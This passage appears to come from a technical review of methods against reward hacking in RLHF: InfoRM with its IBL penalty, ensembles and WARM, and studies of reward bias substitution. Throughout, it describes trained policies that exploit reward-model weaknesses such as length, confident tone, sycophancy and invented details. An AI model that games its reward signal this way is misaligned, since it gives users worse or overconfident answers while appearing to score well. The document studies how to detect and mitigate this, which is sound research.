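Miao and colleagues also combined InfoRM with an ensemble and with WARM. The combined methods beat the ordinary ensemble and ordinary WARM by more than InfoRM alone did:

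| Lead in percentage points | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM over the ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 |
| InfoRM with ensemble over the ensemble | 33.1 | 40.1 | 20.6 | 56.7 |
| InfoRM over WARM | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 |
| InfoRM with WARM over WARM | 30.4 | 60.0 | 16.8 | 49.0 |

The lead grew in all eight cases, which suggests that compression and averaging correct partly different errors. The table doesn't compare the combined methods directly with InfoRM alone, so the size of the extra benefit is uncertain.

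### Four language models in 2025

In 2025, Miao and colleagues repeated the dialogue experiment with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained the reward models on the Anthropic data. PPO then used roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. This time they tested all three ensemble rules. The table again gives the wins and losses of InfoRM, used without any penalty on the policy:

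| Opponent | Anthropic prompts | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 58.5 / 13.9 | 40.5 / 20.1 | 75.5 / 8.6 | 71.1 / 13.4 |
| Standard | Harmless | 63.6 / 7.6 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 69.7 / 5.9 |
| Standard with KL | Helpful | 64.4 / 9.9 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 62.1 / 14.7 |
| Standard with KL | Harmless | 34.9 / 28.4 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
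| Ensemble, mean | Helpful | 49.2 / 15.3 | 37.3 / 21.3 | 40.3 / 20.2 | 34.8 / 22.0 |
| Ensemble, mean | Harmless | 54.3 / 11.8 | 52.7 / 11.7 | 45.6 / 28.1 | 49.6 / 19.9 |
| Ensemble, WCO | Helpful | 44.0 / 17.7 | 36.1 / 21.6 | 55.5 / 16.0 | 46.2 / 17.6 |
| Ensemble, WCO | Harmless | 49.1 / 16.3 | 49.4 / 12.9 | 56.8 / 20.1 | 53.1 / 17.4 |
| Ensemble, UWO | Helpful | 48.7 / 15.6 | 37.5 / 20.4 | 49.7 / 19.6 | 44.9 / 19.6 |
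| Ensemble, UWO | Harmless | 53.6 / 13.1 | 53.6 / 11.3 | 52.7 / 21.4 | 53.2 / 16.7 |
| WARM | Helpful | 61.1 / 12.3 | 46.8 / 19.7 | 59.8 / 14.9 | 58.2 / 15.1 |
| WARM | Harmless | 56.5 / 10.9 | 56.1 / 9.7 | 59.3 / 18.1 | 57.8 / 14.3 |

Miao and colleagues also tested the policies on AlpacaFarm and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety prompts. Across all four test sets, InfoRM beat the ensembles in all 48 comparisons. Its smallest lead was 8.9 points, over the mean ensemble with Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaFarm. In 27 of the 48 comparisons, GPT-4 called at least a third of the pairs a tie, so the two policies' answers were often about equally good. No ensemble rule was consistently the strongest, since WCO came closest to InfoRM with Llama2-7B and the mean came closest with Mistral-7B.

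The KL penalty was much more competitive with InfoRM on safety prompts. On the Anthropic harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons against the standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8% when the language model was Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama3-8B, it won 25.1% and lost 27.3%. Results on PKU-SafeRLHF were similar, with InfoRM winning 31.5% and losing 35.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, and winning 24.0% and losing 27.1% with Llama3-8B. InfoRM led by 5 to 15 points with the other two language models.

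InfoRM's win rate over the SFT model stayed stable on helpfulness prompts but declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts late in training. Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking that InfoRM had not removed, and they consider harmlessness prompts more prone to hacking.

On helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, InfoRM led the standard reward model by 20.4 points when the standard model was used without a KL penalty and by 51.0 when it was used with one. The penalty therefore seems to have made the standard policy considerably less helpful, though it also made it much better on safety prompts. A developer who cared equally about helpfulness and safety would still choose InfoRM over the penalised standard model in these tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, InfoRM was 47.4 points ahead on helpfulness and 8.1 behind on harmlessness.

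### A penalty in InfoRM's own representation

To deal with the remaining hacking, Miao and colleagues added IBL, a penalty on answers that InfoRM represents very differently from those of the SFT model. They first encode many SFT answers with InfoRM and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting vectors. If a policy's answer has representation $s$ and reward $r$, the policy then receives

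$$r - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the SFT answers vary in each direction. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one coordinate and 0.1 in another, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. An answer 0.5 away from the mean only in the first coordinate has a distance of 0.5, while one 0.5 away only in the second has a distance of 5. In a test on Llama2-7B, this measure separated answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking from normal ones, but ordinary Euclidean distance did not.

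IBL lets the policy change its wording freely as long as InfoRM's representation of the answer remains typical of SFT answers. But the penalty misses any exploit that InfoRM can't distinguish from an ordinary answer. An unusually good answer may also lose reward because its representation is far from those of the SFT answers.

Miao and colleagues connect IBL to worst-case optimization. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot s$, and that training has narrowed the true weights to a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$. Under their assumptions, the region is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on $\Sigma$ and whose size depends on a constant $B$. The lowest reward that any weights in the region give an answer is

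$$\min_\theta \; \theta \cdot s = \hat\theta \cdot s - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}$$

This has the same form as IBL, except that IBL measures distance from the mean rather than from zero. It resembles a WCO ensemble with infinitely many members that share one encoder. As with an ensemble of linear heads, the worst case doesn't cover mistakes in the shared encoder. The derivation also assumes that the SFT model wrote the answers in the preference data, but these experiments used Anthropic's existing data. It assumes a linear decoder too, which InfoRM doesn't have. The result therefore explains why IBL might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

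The next table gives the wins and losses of InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone and against InfoRM with a KL penalty:

| Language model | InfoRM alone, helpful | InfoRM alone, harmless | InfoRM with KL, helpful | InfoRM with KL, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
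| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

Adding the IBL penalty to InfoRM improved results clearly on harmlessness prompts and slightly on helpfulness prompts. IBL beat a KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness but by at least 34 points on helpfulness. Both penalties therefore seem to reduce hacking on harmlessness prompts, but the KL penalty also prevents much of the improvement on helpfulness prompts.

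Adding IBL also took InfoRM from losing to the standard reward model with a KL penalty to beating it. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM with IBL won 42.1% of comparisons on the Anthropic harmlessness prompts and lost 18.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lost 27.1% on these prompts, down from 37.8% without IBL and below its share of wins. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it won 41.5% and lost 17.5% with Llama3-8B, and won 35.5% and lost 20.6% with Qwen2.5-7B.

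These comparisons change the reward model and the penalty at the same time, and the tables don't directly compare InfoRM and a standard reward model under the same KL penalty. With Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, InfoRM with IBL beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty by 23 to 27 points on harmlessness, but beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by only about 6. This is indirect evidence that InfoRM is still the better reward model when both have a KL penalty.

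Miao and colleagues also tried stopping training when the share of answers with outlying representations rose. On Llama2-7B, this substantially improved the policy trained against the standard reward model. That policy then did better on both AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness prompts than one trained against the same reward model with a KL penalty. Some of InfoRM's large lead over the standard model therefore comes from the standard policy's deterioration late in training, and would disappear if a developer stopped training at the right time.

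### The mix of prompts

Miao and colleagues also report results with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, a mix they expected to cause less hacking. The table compares these with the Llama2-7B results from the equal mix.

| Comparison | Anthropic prompts | Equal mix | Two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard with KL | Helpful | 64.4 / 9.9 | 49.0 / 19.5 |
| InfoRM against standard with KL | Harmless | 34.9 / 28.4 | 44.4 / 11.4 |
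| InfoRM against WARM | Helpful | 61.1 / 12.3 | 41.1 / 25.5 |
| InfoRM against WARM | Harmless | 56.5 / 10.9 | 49.3 / 12.2 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | Helpful | 28.2 / 24.2 | 26.3 / 24.0 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | Harmless | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.5 / 19.8 |

When training included fewer harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's lead over the KL penalty on those prompts grew from 6.5 to 33.0 points, and IBL's benefit on them fell from 22.9 to 8.7. Both changes fit the explanation that harmlessness prompts cause most of the hacking that InfoRM doesn't prevent.

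However, the mix may not be the only difference between the two columns. In the two-to-one results for InfoRM against the standard model, the KL penalty, the ensemble and WARM, 22 of the 24 percentages are the same as in the 2024 paper, and the other two differ by at most 0.2 points. These results therefore appear to come from the earlier experiment, which started from Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-7B is based on Llama2-7B but was fine-tuned differently, and the settings of the competing methods may also have differed.

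### Were the baselines strong enough?

Researchers usually know best how to make their own method work, and may put less effort into its competitors. Miao and colleagues did tune some competitors carefully. In both papers they chose the KL weight from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. In the 2024 paper they also tried three learning rates each for the standard reward model, the KL penalty and WARM. They selected the best settings using the same GPT-4 comparisons that they report, which slightly favours the competitors.

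InfoRM's lead depended heavily on the learning rate. On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM led WARM by 15.6 points at WARM's best learning rate and by more than 31 at the other two. With a KL weight of 0.001, cutting the learning rate to one fifth of its best value increased InfoRM's lead over the standard reward model from 29.5 points to 52.3, a larger effect than removing the KL penalty had. The published results of the learning-rate search don't include the ensemble, so some of InfoRM's lead over it could come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

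WARM's results also changed between the two papers. In 2024, it was InfoRM's closest competitor on three of the four test sets. In 2025, InfoRM beat WARM by more than it beat any ensemble in all sixteen combinations of language model and test set. The reason is unclear, but WARM's performance probably depends heavily on how it is set up.

Results from another researcher support this. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) trained reward models based on four language models and measured their average accuracy on six preference datasets. WARM was only 0.2 to 1.2 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model. Adding an instruction telling the reward model to judge the answer raised WARM's accuracy by another 3.6 to 4.8 points. Xue's own method also uses such instructions, but it averages one reward model's scores across several instructions and with different parts of its output layer randomly switched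 off. With the instructions added to WARM, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

Xue's version of WARM also differs from the original. It averages three checkpoints from a single training run rather than separately fine-tuned models. Checkpoints from one run are likely to share more errors, so a poor result for Xue's version is weak evidence about how well the original works.

Miao and colleagues don't say in their training descriptions how many reward models each ensemble contained. Coste and colleagues found that four members usually did about as well as five, so the number matters little unless the ensembles were very small. It matters more whether the members had different pretraining, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles.

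The descriptions don't give the number of random seeds either, and the tables have no error bars, so the narrowest results could be due to chance. If a test set had 500 prompts, for example, InfoRM's 2.2-point deficit with Llama3-8B would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. Leads of 30 or 40 points that recur across four language models are much harder to explain by chance.

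Using GPT-4 to judge the answers also adds uncertainty. If GPT-4 favours long answers, the win rates probably understate InfoRM's lead over the standard reward model, whose policies write longer ones. Miao and colleagues didn't measure answer length for the ensembles or WARM, so the bias could favour either side in those comparisons. They cite earlier studies in which GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human judges, but they also found in 2024 that the wording of GPT-4's instructions affected the win rates. All the policies had at most 8 billion parameters.

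### What each method costs

InfoRM needs less compute than an ensemble. Li and colleagues' timings imply that training one InfoRM model takes about 30% as long as training five standard reward models, and InfoRM scores each answer only once.

Miao and colleagues estimate that IBL also takes less computation than a KL penalty. Calculating the distance takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the representation's size, or about 65,000 for 256 coordinates. For each token in the answer, a full KL calculation covers every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, which typically has 30,000 to 150,000 entries. IBL may avoid even more computation by not running the SFT model on every answer, as a KL penalty requires. It uses the representation that InfoRM already computes to produce the score. Miao and colleagues don't report measured running times for the two penalties.

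### Results from other research groups

The closest independent check is Yang and colleagues' dialogue experiment, which also used Qwen2.5-7B, ShareGPT, Anthropic's data and PPO. Their CausalRM policy led the standard policy by 42.7 points but led the InfoRM policy by only 28.6, which suggests that InfoRM did better than the standard model, as Miao and colleagues found. InfoRM's advantage appears much smaller than the lead of about 60 points in Miao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B results, although it can't be calculated by subtracting one of CausalRM's leads from the other.

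In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, InfoRM did not improve on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on average, though they were testing their own competing method, DIR, and used different training data. The clearest disagreement is in mathematics, where Yang and colleagues' InfoRM policy became much less accurate during training while the standard policy improved slightly.

The mathematics result may depend on the compression weight, so it doesn't show that compression is unsuitable for such problems. Yang and colleagues gave InfoRM a hundred times the weight they gave CausalRM, using the value that Miao and colleagues had tuned on dialogue data. Such strong compression may have removed information about the final answer that mattered little for predicting the preference labels but was essential for the policy. A fairer test would tune the weight separately for mathematics. Until someone does that,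 developers using InfoRM on a new kind of task can't assume that the recommended weight will work, and need an independent measure of quality to check it.

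## Does removing one bias stop exploitation or move it to another feature?

ODIN, DIR and similar methods are meant to stop a reward model from rewarding one feature, such as length. The policy is still trained to get a higher score, and the reward model may overrate other features too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can push the policy towards another, and that the usual tests can't detect this.

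### Two correlated features

The main example is length and confidence. Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add hedges. Reward models often score confident answers higher, even when the answers differ only in stated confidence. A policy penalized for length can therefore gain reward in two ways by cutting hedges, because the answer becomes shorter and sounds more confident, whether or not it is right.

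A small model shows how this works. Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length, one per unit of confidence and one per unit of true quality. Among the SFT model's answers, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly better (0.3), while confidence is unrelated to quality. A policy that fully optimises this reward under a KL penalty of weight $\eta$ has the averages

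$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[y_j] = \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the reward per unit of feature $k$ and $\Sigma_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ among the SFT answers. At $\eta = 1$, the averages are:

| Reward | Length | Confidence | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| With the reward for length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles average confidence, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. The original reward held confidence down by favouring long answers, which tended to be less confident. Quality falls because longer answers tended to be better. If they had also tended to be more confident, the same correction would have lowered confidence too. The effect on each other feature therefore depends on how it varies with length in the SFT model's answers, not on a fixed amount of effort moving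 from one feature to another.

### A length penalty and overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. For each penalty, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps.

They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Another language model checked the answers against the known ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, served as a check on general ability. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals for the largest penalty:

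| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161 to 179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% (60 to 63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% (29 to 52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% (82 to 85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.62 to 0.69) |

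Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both measures got worse at the largest penalty but changed little without a penalty, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from ordinary GRPO.

Most of that damage was lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but confidence rose by only 4 points. The policy was wrong more often and no less sure, which is a real harm. But this is weaker evidence that the policy had started optimizing for confidence than a large rise in confidence would be. Stating a probability for a trivia answer is also different from sounding confident in ordinary answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the policies' reward depended more on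 confidence after the penalty, and they didn't count refusals, which would lower TriviaQA accuracy.

There was little exploitation of length to correct. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although a limit of 256 tokens may have held them back. With the largest penalty, answers ended up shorter than the starting model's, so the penalty may have created a bias towards short answers instead of removing one towards long answers.

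Sycophancy didn't change significantly. When a user questioned a correct answer, policies switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% at the middle penalty and 60% at the largest. The starting model already switched 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This gave the researchers some reason to expect that a length penalty could favour endorsement. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict had no reliable relation to the length of the response.

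The Skywork model has other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the Skywork scores with the preferences of a stronger language model. For 10 of the 17 features they tested, Skywork gave higher scores to answers with the feature, while the stronger model preferred answers without it. These features included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from an official.

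### Possible outcomes of a correction

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They look at the change in average true reward and at the averages of spurious features that the correction didn't target:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
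|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper classifies the GRPO result at the largest penalty as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the other spurious feature.

A feature counts as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because a longer answer may be more complete. A rise in a partly useful feature therefore doesn't count as substitution, even if the policy increases it past the point where it helps.

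The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer uses to fit the correction. In one of their simulations, the reward depended on length and its square, so the fitted correction varied with the average length of those answers. When fitted to one set of answers, the correction reduced the reward for length and lowered true reward by 0.10. When fitted to a set of shorter answers, it increased the reward for length and raised true reward by 0.14. The reward model and the SFT model were the same in both cases.

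### Why scores on fixed answers are not enough

Reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from these answers can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof keeps the benchmark, the original reward and the corrected reward the same and changes only the SFT model. As in the earlier example, the original reward gives one point per unit of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes the reward for length. In the benchmark, the three features are uncorrelated. The table shows four SFT models and the effect of the correction at $\eta = 1$:

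| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each benchmark score is the same in all four cases because its inputs have not changed. The policies still differ because each starts from a different SFT model.

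In the case labelled harmful substitution, confidence falls. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, so a correction that reduced both length and flattery would count as contaminated, which seems too strict. The theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the proof would still work.

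The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty, and that the benchmark's answers are distributed differently from the SFT model's. If the benchmark consists of the SFT model's answers, a developer who knows $\eta$ can weight each answer by $e^{r/\eta}$ and estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the SFT model rarely produces, as it often does when it exploits a reward.

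Benchmarks can still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the quality of the results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Both correlations are well below 1, and the theorem rules out a guarantee.

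Accuracy benchmarks also don't measure the scale of reward scores. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the policy behaves as if the KL weight had doubled. An apparent benefit of debiasing could then come from the policy staying closer to the reference model.

A second theorem shows that the developer can tell the outcomes apart if they know the average true reward and the average of every untargeted spurious feature in both policies' answers. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, they are hard to obtain, because true reward needs a trustworthy measure and the list of spurious features has to be complete. Averages can also hide a change, for example if the policy becomes more confident on half the prompts and less confident on the other half.

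### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length bias. The method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Mechanistic reward shaping, which Lamparth and Fein had helped develop, removes a length direction from the reward model's internal vector.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each reward model then picked the best answer to each prompt, once with the correction and once without it.

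Calibration seemed to work on the pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, where the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval results for shaping followed by calibration. The win rate is against the answers that the uncorrected model picked and is statistically adjusted for length.

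| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | Correlation within prompts, corrected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 / 0.048 | 54.4% / 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 / −0.099 | 46.2% / 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 / −0.065 | 51.5% / 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 / −0.138 | 51.7% / 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 / −0.228 | 51.8% / 51.2% |

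Calibration left all four newer models favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and all five models favouring longer ones on the mathematics problems. With the Allen Institute model, it also lowered mathematics accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Shaping reduced the correlation with length in all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four. Shaping may do better partly because it learns the length direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, while calibration and ODIN's penalty pool different prompts.

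A developer could have found this problem without training a policy, by measuring the reward's correlation with length within prompts on fixed answers. But that correlation wouldn't have predicted the win rates. Shaping nearly eliminated the Allen Institute model's correlation with length and produced the worst win rate in the table. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest bias towards short answers, yet its win rate rose slightly.

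Most of these differences are small, and the win rate's length adjustment is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues also used calibration at its standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model. They didn't measure other features of the selected answers, so the losses could come from substitution or overcorrection. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to their warning about testing than to their claim that bias moves to another feature.

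### What published work reports

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Those five include calibration and shaping, based on the experiment above, and Singhal and colleagues' study of length. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers, though a length penalty can be expected to change it.

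They describe ODIN as an example of a correction for a single feature and also cite DIR, but they don't cite or classify InfoRM. By their criteria, the evidence for ODIN and DIR is incomplete in the same way as the evidence for the twelve works that reported better policies. The experiments didn't track how confident or sycophantic the policies became. Li and colleagues tested DIR against flattery and formatting only by scoring fixed answers.

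### Does the argument reach compression?

InfoRM doesn't target a named feature, so it falls outside the formal definition of a single-feature correction. The proof about benchmarks still applies, because it requires only two reward models, however the second was derived from the first. If compression turned the original reward in the proof into the corrected one, the same four SFT models would produce the same four outcomes. InfoRM's higher accuracy on RewardBench therefore can't show that a policy trained against it will exploit less.

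Lamparth and colleagues similarly extend their classification to methods that change the training loss of direct preference optimization. These methods have no separate correction to examine, but the policies trained with and without the change can still be compared. The same comparison would work for InfoRM and a standard reward model.

Compression may make substitution less likely because it penalizes every feature, so it can remove several weak spurious features at once, including ones that nobody has named. But it keeps features that predict the labels well, even if they are spurious. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the more confident one 70%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the simple model from earlier, which penalizes each feature separately, would drop length and keep confidence. The policy could then gain reward by sounding more confident, but not by writing longer answers.

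Some exploits may share a cause that compression could remove. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues, who found that sycophantic and padded answers occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's representation. A policy trained to exploit either weakness also exploited the other more. When exploits overlap like this, a method that acts on the whole representation might reduce both.

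Miao and colleagues' check for outlying representations is only partly adequate as a test. It examines the policy's own answers and doesn't require a list of features, but a policy could make every answer as confident as the SFT model's most confident ones without producing any outliers. Their experiments compared the quality and length of policies' answers, but not how confident the answers were. InfoRM's failure in mathematics, where its policy often stopped before giving a final answer, also shows that length alone is a poor measure of success.

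### How the methods' developers could reply

The GRPO experiment may not show how ODIN or DIR would behave, because it used a much cruder correction. Its fixed penalty per token applies even when the reward model doesn't overrate length. ODIN and DIR instead try to remove the reward model's dependence on length, so they shouldn't make answers shorter than quality requires. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with either method.

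They could also point to their policy results. If an independent measure of quality improves, the policy may be better overall even if it has become slightly more confident. DIR's policy also became much more accurate on TriviaQA, whereas accuracy fell under the length penalty. This is evidence against the idea that every length correction harms factual answers, but it doesn't show whether the policy's confidence matched its accuracy.

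This reply is weaker when another language model judges quality. If the judge also prefers confident answers, it will score a shift toward exploiting confidence as an improvement. Ensembles have a similar weakness, because their members won't disagree about confidence if they all overrate it.

DIR could use more bias predictors, one for each feature to remove. This would leave the policy fewer features to exploit, but a reward model that ignores those features on a fixed set of answers may still depend on them when it scores the policy's answers. The policy could also exploit features that have no predictor.

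### What an adequate test would report

Most of the following requirements come from Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations. A test of a debiased reward model would report:

- results for two policies that start from the same SFT model and train with the same settings, one against the original reward and one against the corrected reward;
- the quality of both policies' answers, measured by something that doesn't share the reward model's biases, such as human ratings or known solutions;
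- the averages of untargeted features in those answers, with error bars, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- the remaining dependence on the targeted feature among answers to the same prompt;
- the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, so that readers can tell a change in scale from a change in what the model rewards;
- results for at least two SFT models from different families, and for corrections fitted to data from different kinds of annotator;
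- results at several strengths of the correction if quality falls, since a weaker version may work if the original one merely went too far.

For InfoRM, the last item would mean varying the compression weight. The list of untargeted features would include every spurious feature the developer can measure.

Testing two rewards on two SFT models with four seeds each takes 16 training runs. Best-of-n sampling needs less compute as a first check because it involves no policy training, but it moves the policy less than reinforcement learning can. The GRPO experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't meet this standard either. Even a test that meets the standard can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.
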